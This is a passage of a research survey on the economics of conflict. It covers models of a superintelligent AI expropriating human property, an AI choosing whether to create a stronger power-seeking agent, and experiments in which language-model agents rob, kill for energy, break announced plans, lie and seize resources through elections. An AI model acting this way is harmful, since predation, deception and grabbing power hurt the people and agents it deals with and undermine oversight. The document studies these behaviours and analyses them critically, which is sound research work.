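| Income per period after taking everything (s) | δ needed for the ASI to limit its taking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 40 or more | No δ is high enough |

Exit keeps s low only if production can move. Owners can transfer code or money to another jurisdiction, but they can't move a mine or a data centre. Exit also requires that rival ASIs take less than the local one, and Thompson notes that they might collude.

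For trapped people, s is low only if the ASI cannot use their land, metals and electricity better than they can. Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, appeals to comparative advantage, but that argument is about labour. Growth makes the problem worse. With δ = 0.8 and no growth, skimming is worth 200 to the ASI and stealing 140. If the human economy grows by 2% per period, while the seized assets yield 10 at first and 20% more each period, skimming is worth 217 and stealing 300. Greater patience made skimming more attractive without growth, but here it makes stealing more attractive.

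In Thompson's bleakest case, the ASI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, so there is nothing worth stealing. If the ASI wants zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. It will accept these terms if β, the weight it gives to goods that arrive later, is at least I/E, where E is the value of the trade and I is what it gets by ignoring people. With E = 50 and I = 20, β must be at least 0.4. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's research on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

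The payment would have to be something people use up, such as medical treatment, because a stronger party could otherwise take it back. The ASI does not have that option in the model. People would also have to refuse together to produce a surplus, although each might hope to produce a little and hide it.

Thompson concludes that full predation occurs only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail. His cases also assume that people produce something the ASI wants. If an ASI needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, he suggests they could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they would pay with.

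Where the conditions do hold, an ASI limits what it takes, but property is still not secure. An ASI that takes 40 in every period lives by predation, and Thompson accepts that the same logic applies to a slave-owner who keeps slaves healthy because they produce more.

### Reluctance to create a stronger agent

Thompson assumes that the ASI can control any agents it creates, whereas Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from the possibility that it cannot.

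He borrows the "jungle" economy from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Strength alone decides who owns what, and a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one without spending anything on the fight. People have strengths from 0 to 1. An AI that makes paperclips starts with strength 0 and can gain strength y by spending c(y), after which it takes the resources of everyone weaker.

Suppose 100 units of resources are spread evenly across owners' strengths from 0 to 1, and an AI must use c(y) units to reach strength y. If c(y) = 50y, each increase in strength lets the AI take twice the resources it uses, so it builds up to full strength, takes all 100 units and has 50 left after subtracting what it used. If c(y) = 100y², it stops at y = 0.5, takes 50 units and has 25 left. The AI must also build each increase in strength from resources it has already taken, so it needs some way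 to take from the weakest owners without using any resources first.

Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires an AI whose goal is to gain power. Such an AI would be stronger than the paperclip maker and would take its resources for its own purpose. The paperclip maker foresees this, so it never switches on the power-seeking AI and gets its resources by voluntary trade instead. It has the same problem with its offspring as people who fear losing control of an AI. It can still switch on research AIs safely, because they have no power to take anything.

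The paperclip maker refrains from switching on a power-seeking offspring only if it distrusts the offspring enough. Suppose the paperclip maker has 10 units, and the offspring would win 100 and hand them over with probability t. Switching the offspring on leaves the paperclip maker better off on average when 100t > 10, so any chance of loyalty above 10% is enough. Copies with the same weights might be far more likely than that to be loyal. Gans considers giving the offspring the goal of serving its creator, but doubts that this would work, because the offspring could never be sure that its job was finished and might go on gathering power rather than switch itself off.

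He leaves open whether an AI could improve itself directly and keep its original goals. If it could, it would need no offspring and the takeover would go ahead. His argument also covers only what AIs choose to create, and a person who wants a power-seeking agent can still build one.

### How people have protected property without a state

If several powers survive and none can dominate, they still have to protect their property from each other. Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, survey economists' debate over how well people can do this without a government. The debate began in the early 1970s, when Winston Bush, Gordon Tullock and others concluded that people would waste too much on predation. Michael Taylor was more hopeful, because people who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate on the condition that others do too.

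The economist Harold Demsetz proposed that property rights appear once a resource is valuable enough. His examples included the Montagnais of Labrador, who created rights to beaver ponds when the fur trade made beavers more valuable. But a more valuable resource is also more worth fighting over. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner 2009) mentions Nigeria, where the discovery of oil increased conflict.

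In this model, each of N owners can invest in goods that others may steal, live on subsistence goods that nobody can steal, buy arms, or contribute to a common system of protection. When owners make all these choices at the same time, nobody contributes to protection. One more unit of protection makes an owner's goods safer, but it reduces what the owner can steal from others by the same amount, so the owner is worse off by the unit of resources contributed.

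Owners do contribute to protection if they can commit to it before arming, because protection makes theft less profitable and everyone then buys fewer arms. The table shows how many goods each owner ends up with if each starts with 100 units, each invested unit makes 10 goods, and owners have no natural advantage in defending their property.

| Number of owners | Anarchy | Contributions committed in advance | Ruler who spends all taxes on protection |
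|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 667 | 667 |
| 4 | 250 | 400 | 571 |
| 10 | 100 | 182 | 526 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 | 508 |

If property were perfectly secure and took no resources to protect, each owner would have 1,000. Contributions to joint protection work well between two owners but stop at 19, because each hopes that the others will contribute. With 30 owners, everyone lives on goods that cannot be stolen. A thousand agents that each owned property would be far too many to sustain contributions, but if they acted for four firms, they might manage a joint system.

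Boyce and Bruner find the same pattern in history. In fifteenth-century Valencia, farmers along an irrigation canal took water in turn, so the next in line had a reason to watch the one before, and a council of farmers punished waste. In the California gold rush, miners' meetings fixed the size of claims, and neighbours helped drive off claim jumpers. Between 5,000 and 10,000 miners had arrived by the end of 1848, and another 40,000 people came in 1849. As numbers grew, miners left the protecting to others and the system broke down.

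A ruler avoids this problem by taxing everyone, but can also keep the money. In the model with four owners, a selfish ruler taxes each of them 75 of their 100 units, spends 75 of the 300 on protection and keeps 225. The owners no longer buy arms, but each still ends up with 250 goods, the same as under anarchy. William the Conqueror took back lands he had granted and sold them to higher bidders. Nobles made King John accept Magna Carta in 1215 after some 2,000 of them had marched on London.

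Competition between protectors might limit such abuse, as exit does in Thompson's model. According to Powell and Stringham, David Friedman argued that private police firms would have reasons to settle disputes by bargaining. But Robert Nozick expected one firm to become dominant and turn into a minimal state. Anthony de Jasay held that people who run a state serve their own interests first.

In Boyce and Bruner's model, a selfish ruler leaves each owner as much as they would have under anarchy, because owners would otherwise reject the ruler. If people would lose everything to stronger agents under anarchy, such a ruler could leave them nothing.

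## What do language-model agents do when they can take or produce?

Researchers study language-model agents by placing them in small simulated worlds and counting how often they produce, take or fight. On each turn, a program sends every agent a text that describes its situation and lists its possible actions. The agent replies with one, and the program works out the result. The lists differ a great deal between experiments, and an agent can rob only if its list includes robbery.

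### Farming or robbing

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, gave nine GPT-3.5 agents a choice similar to the basic model's. Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 units of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, rob another agent, propose a trade or donate something. Farming produced a random amount of food, between zero and one unit per unit of land.

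The victim of a robbery could resist or submit. If it resisted, the robber's chance of winning was

p = 1 / (1 + exp(s2 − s1)),

where s1 is the robber's strength and s2 the victim's. This is the difference form with k = 1, except that strength was a fixed trait, so nobody could arm. Most strengths were close to 0.7. An agent with a strength of 0.9 would beat one with 0.5 only 60% of the time.

Submission was permanent. The subordinate could no longer refuse its superior, who was supposed to protect it from other robbers. If the superior later submitted to someone else, its subordinates went with it.

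In the run that Dai and colleagues plot, more than 60% of the early actions were robberies. By day 21 every agent had submitted, directly or through others, to a single one. The other baseline runs ended the same way. These are the averages over 85 runs, which include runs with altered settings:

| Share of all actions | Before everyone had submitted to one agent | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
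| Trade offers | 13% | 23% |
| Robbery | 39% | 4% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31% | 1% |

The agents never donated anything. Dai and colleagues compare the result to the theory of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. In Hirshleifer's terms, anarchy gave way to hierarchy. Robbery fell, but property did not become secure, because the rules prevented subordinates from resisting a superior who wanted their food or land.

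Scarcity does not fully explain the early robberies. Ten units of land produced 5 units of food on an average day, five times what an agent ate, and on the first day nobody had more than 2 units of food to steal. Land was more worth stealing, because each unit would produce half a unit of food a day from then on. The prompt also described the agents as self-interested and eager for status.

The odds of winning do not explain the submissions either. The researchers instructed agents to submit only if they were sure they would rarely win, but at these strengths even a weak agent could expect to win about 40% of its fights. The agents seem to have reacted to the defeats they remembered. When they could remember only one day, they took more than 90 days on average to unite under one agent. Their behavior also depended on how the researchers sampled the model's answers. When the researchers restricted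 GPT-3.5 to its more probable answers, the agents only robbed and resisted.

### Agents without food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) place agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on the 1996 simulation Sugarscape, without telling them to survive or to be selfish. Moving takes 2 units of energy and staying put takes 1. A square with food gives 50. An agent whose energy runs out dies. Agents can share energy, use 150 units to create an offspring, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt lists no penalty for attacking and no means of defence.

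In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food. An agent that killed the other could stay alive twice as long. Another version of the test added one sentence to the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked, told it is a game | Shared energy, told it is a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
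| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but there were probably six, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the spread in the number of gifts also fits six observations. With so few trials, five attacks in six are compatible with a true rate between 36% and almost 100%, and zero attacks with a rate of up to 39%. If the extra sentence made no difference, a change as large as GPT-4o's would still occur about 8% of the time.

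The write-up's text also describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as peaceful only without the game sentence, but its table shows the opposite. The abstract links attack rates above 80% to the strongest models, but only GPT-4o exceeded 80%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

The same world with plenty of food shows the choice between taking and producing more clearly. Up to 60 agents lived in it for 1,000 steps. In a printed example, one agent held 343 units of energy, so killing it would have yielded as much energy as seven squares of food. Agents that cared only about energy would attack such an agent whenever attacking needed no resources. Yet only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked, while GPT-4.1 mini mostly tried to reproduce and shared little.

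Masumori and Ikegami also tested whether agents would give up a task to stay alive. They told an agent to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. When the only route crossed lethal poison, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in a third of trials. If this carried over to fights, the threat of deletion would deter GPT-4o more than GPT-4.1. These rates also appear to rest on six trials.

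### Building industry or weapons

Welfare Diplomacy, which Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues published in 2023, was an early game that made language models choose between arms and output. It changes the scoring of the board game Diplomacy, in which countries fight over supply centres with armies and fleets. Each year a country earns one welfare point for each supply centre that it does not use to support a military unit, so a country with six centres and four units earns two points. The best models of the time reached high total welfare, but other players could exploit them.

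*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which 20 GPT-5 mini agents face a similar choice. Each agent starts with 15 blocks of industry and 5 of military force, and has about five neighbours. On each of up to 40 turns, it uses its industry to make more industry or more force, and may attack one neighbour. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has more force than its target. Both sides then lose as much force as the target had, and the attacker takes one block of industry for each block of force it has left.

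The larger force always wins, as in a contest with unlimited decisiveness. Suppose an agent with 8 blocks of force attacks a neighbour that has 5. Both lose 5, and the attacker takes 3 blocks of industry. The victim now has no force, so another neighbour with only 3 blocks of force can take 3 more blocks of industry.

Polluting industry and military force also use up a shared natural stock, and everybody loses if it runs out. The researchers told the agents, falsely, that they could restore this stock.

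In 96 exploratory runs, attacks were almost three times as common when agents could see what their neighbours held. This openness can save resources in the basic model, but when the larger force always wins, a raider can also use it to find neighbours that are safe to rob. Some of the extra attacks occurred because runs with openness lasted longer, and each combination of settings was run only once.

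Scarcity had a different effect here than in the test without food. When the researchers told agents how little of a small shared stock remained, attacks fell from 284 to 223 per run. Raids in this game win industry and cannot replace the stock, so agents may have seen little point in fighting over what was left. Every run with the small stock still ended in collapse.

Bhandary and colleagues recorded what the agents built, but they compared the settings by attacks, survival and the remaining stock. Their results therefore do not test whether agents arm as heavily as G = mR/(1 + m) predicts.

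### More rivals, a known end and punishment

The game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) has no production. In each round an agent either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The prompt ranks the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers: attacking a peaceful rival, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being the only one not to attack. A game lasts at most ten rounds, but in the baseline version the agents don't know this.

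Chupilkin ran four models through four versions of the game, 20 times each, for 320 games in all. The table shows how many games ended in war. The last column shows the share of individual agents that attacked, calculated from his counts of attackers.

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All games | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% | 49% |
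| Three agents, unknown length | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% | 62% |
| Two agents, told there are ten rounds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Two agents, with public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% | 26% |

A third agent makes war more likely even if nobody becomes more aggressive, because one more party might attack. But the agents also became more aggressive, and the share that attacked rose from 49% to 62%. In their written reasoning, they more often mentioned the danger that somebody would strike first.

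In its baseline reasoning, GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff" and chose the action with the best worst case. An agent that cares about its average payoff would often wait. If, for example, the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 1 and 0 per round and the chance of another round is 75%, lasting peace at 3 per round is worth 12. Waiting is then better on average unless the agent thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to attack.

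Once agents knew there were ten rounds, every game ended in war, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first round. This is the textbook result, because an attack in the last round goes unpunished. Agents therefore have no reason to keep the peace in the ninth round, and the same is true of every earlier round. Some agents wrote out this reasoning step by step.

Models may repeat textbook results even where they don't apply. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve openly published models in standard games from experimental economics. In one variant of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating was always the better choice, but three of the ten models that could be assessed still defected in the final round.

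Bin Tareaf also tested punishment, which truces between patient agents depend on. Each of four agents could put some of its 20 points into a common pot that benefited everyone. In one version, an agent could also pay 1 point to take 3 points from another. This option raises contributions in human experiments, but it lowered them in four of the nine models with usable results. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. If larger models respond the same way, agents that retaliate against each other might cooperate less.

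### What talk changes

When Chupilkin let agents send non-binding public messages, the number of wars fell from 52 to 34. The entire decline came in the first round, where wars fell from 51 to 33, even though agents couldn't read a message until the round after it was written. Apparently, knowing about the channel and having a message of their own to write was enough to make the agents hold back.

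The number of agents that attacked fell by almost half, from 79 to 41 out of 160. The number of wars fell by only a third, because a single attacker is enough to start a war. In games that stayed peaceful, some agents tried to make rules. One GPT-5 agent suggested that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it a round in advance, which would remove the advantage of surprise if both sides followed the rule.

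In Bhandary and colleagues' game, agents could announce whom they planned to attack on the next turn, if anyone. With announcements, the share of runs that ended with the shared stock used up fell from 40% to 7%. But the average number of attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and the share of agents still in the game at the end fell from 65% to 35%. Runs that collapse early leave less time for attacks, so some of the increase may come from longer games. Fewer survivors use less of the stock, so collapses may have become rarer partly because the agents eliminated each other.

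Without permission to lie, agents acted differently from what they had announced 44% of the time, and with permission 65% of the time. In most of these cases, they threatened an attack that never came or named one target and struck another. Between 0.4% and 2% of all announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack. Those announcements include threats, so the percentage does not measure how often agents kept promises of peace.

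When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, no run ended in collapse, compared with 13% of runs when they could not. The number of attacks hardly changed. An armed settlement under the threat of force would look similar, since its population would also survive but be far from peaceful.

### Economies without theft

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, gave agents paid work, elections and a way to send each other energy. The actions they describe do not include stealing. They ran 24 worlds with six agents each, some on GPT models and some on DeepSeek models, for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and dropped out when it had none left.

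Agents could earn energy by solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. This counted as production, although a raider would use the same skills to break into a rival's system. The puzzles could have supplied 70 units a day, while six agents needed 18 plus the energy charged for their model calls. But the agents solved only 62 puzzles in the 12 main worlds and lasted 11 days on average.

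In a trial world without work, the agents exchanged dozens of messages but never sent energy. In the 12 main worlds they made 86 transfers, averaging 1.6 units, or about half a day's charge. Many of these kept a poorer agent alive. In 34 cases the recipient could not otherwise have met the next day's charge, and in 30 of those it survived.

Zhang and Shang then removed the consequences of running out of energy in four worlds, though agents could still see their balances and send energy. These worlds had 1 transfer, compared with 41 in four matched worlds. Nearly all of the difference came from two pairs of GPT worlds, because the DeepSeek agents hardly sent any energy even in the matched worlds.

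Agents kept competing for the puzzles even though they could no longer drop out. In the symbolic worlds there were 89 contested elections and 36 promises of puzzles to other agents, and the longest time an agent went without work rose by almost four days. This bears on fights without casualties, because agents with nothing to lose stopped helping each other but kept competing for a rival good.

Elections gave agents a way to take without stealing. In some worlds the winner decided who got the puzzles, while in others the winner had only a title and the program assigned puzzles at random. Winners with real power gave themselves more of the puzzles and left energy more unequally distributed. They also left fewer days without any assignments. One agent won office after promising another a puzzle, gave the puzzles to three others, and later admitted breaking its promise.

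In a world without theft, which corresponds to a secure share of σ = 1, agents can't show restraint because they have no way to steal. Such a world can serve as a baseline for a second one with the same agents, puzzles and starting balances, plus an action that takes energy from others. The drop in solved puzzles from the first world to the second would measure how much insecure property reduces production.

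### Prompts, old models and small samples

GPT-4o seemed to switch from attacking to mostly peaceful behavior when the scenario was labeled a "game". Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its attacks without the label may reflect a real survival instinct. But their prompt also asked agents to describe their thoughts and feelings, which encourages a model to play a character. A model that has read many stories about starvation might write a desperate character without the label and a fair player with it, and the results would look the same as if it had a survival instinct.

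The robberies in *Artificial Leviathan* are equally hard to interpret, because the researchers had described the agents as self-centred. But they also gave each agent an aggressiveness score, and changing those scores made little difference to how often the agents robbed.

Bin Tareaf measured such effects more systematically in over 9,000 runs. When he listed the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in one model and 40 in another. A prompt that described the agent as self-interested eliminated cooperation in two models that had always cooperated. Asking one of these models to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Models also differed widely without these changes. Across experiments, people cooperate in 20% to 50% of choices. Every model fell outside that range, and some never or always cooperated.

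Chupilkin's published prompt lists "attack" before "do nothing". He did not test the opposite order, which might well change his war rates. His comparisons between versions are more reliable than the rates, because in each of the four models a third agent and a known end either increased war or left it unchanged.

Most of these models are also old or small. By late 2026, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were several generations behind the newest models, and the twelve that Bin Tareaf tested could run on a single consumer graphics card. GPT-4o attacked in most of its trials without food, while GPT-4.1, from the same company and period, attacked in none. A rate measured in one model is therefore a poor guide to the rate in its successor.

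Larger samples would help with some of these problems. Distinguishing a 50% attack rate from a 65% one with reasonable confidence takes about 170 games per version. Chupilkin's 80 games are enough to detect large differences, but six trials can reveal only very large ones.

Simulated agents also choose from a list of actions that somebody wrote for them. In the attack on Hugging Face, nobody had listed a break-in as an option, and the agents found the method themselves.

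### Which parameters have researchers varied?

The table sets the experiments beside the parameters of the models.

| Parameter | What researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Removed all food (Masumori and Ikegami); revealed a shrinking shared stock (Bhandary and colleagues) | Three of eight models attacked when there was no food; attacks fell when agents learned the stock was nearly gone |
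| Number of contestants | Two or three (Chupilkin); five, nine or fifteen (Dai and colleagues) | More war with three; little change between five and fifteen |
| Horizon | Told agents when the game ends (Chupilkin) | War in every game |
| Non-binding messages | Allowed messages (Chupilkin) or announcements (Bhandary and colleagues) | Fewer wars in one game; fewer collapses but no fewer attacks in the other |
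| Sight of rivals' arms | Showed or hid neighbours' holdings (Bhandary and colleagues) | Almost three times as many attacks when visible |
| Losses from defeat | Removed the consequences of running out of energy (Zhang and Shang) | Help nearly stopped; competition for work continued |

Lee, Bu and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that groups of two or three agents are too small to show social effects such as the formation of communities. Group size probably matters less for testing a model of two contestants, but results from such small groups may not carry over to thousands of agents.

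None of these experiments varied the resources needed to gain fighting power or make a copy. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, creating an offspring always took 150 units of energy, the amount provided by three squares of food. In a version without attacks, GPT-4o mini agents multiplied quickly, although nobody had told them to. A test of easier copying would lower the energy requirement, allow attacks and record whether offspring join their parent's fights or act for themselves.

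The experiments also don't let agents invest in defence alone. A victim in *Artificial Leviathan* can resist but can't spend anything to improve its odds, and force in Bhandary and colleagues' game serves for both attack and defence. Giving agents walls that can only protect would test Grossman and Kim's prediction that raids stop altogether when fortification takes few resources.

Submission in *Artificial Leviathan* is a binding agreement because the program enforces it. But it is one-sided, and the paper never compares it with a version that agents could break. The contracts and mediators in CoopEval come closer to a binding agreement to limit weapons, although its agents had none.

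To test the basic model directly, researchers could give two agents 100 units each, explain the ratio form and let them divide the units between arms and output. The model predicts that each agent will put 50 units into arms at m = 1 and 67 at m = 2. If each unit produced ten times as many arms for both sides, the number of units put into arms should stay the same under the ratio form and rise under the difference form. Researchers could replace "arms" and "attack" with neutral words and present the choices in random order to see how much of the behaviour comes from the payoffs.
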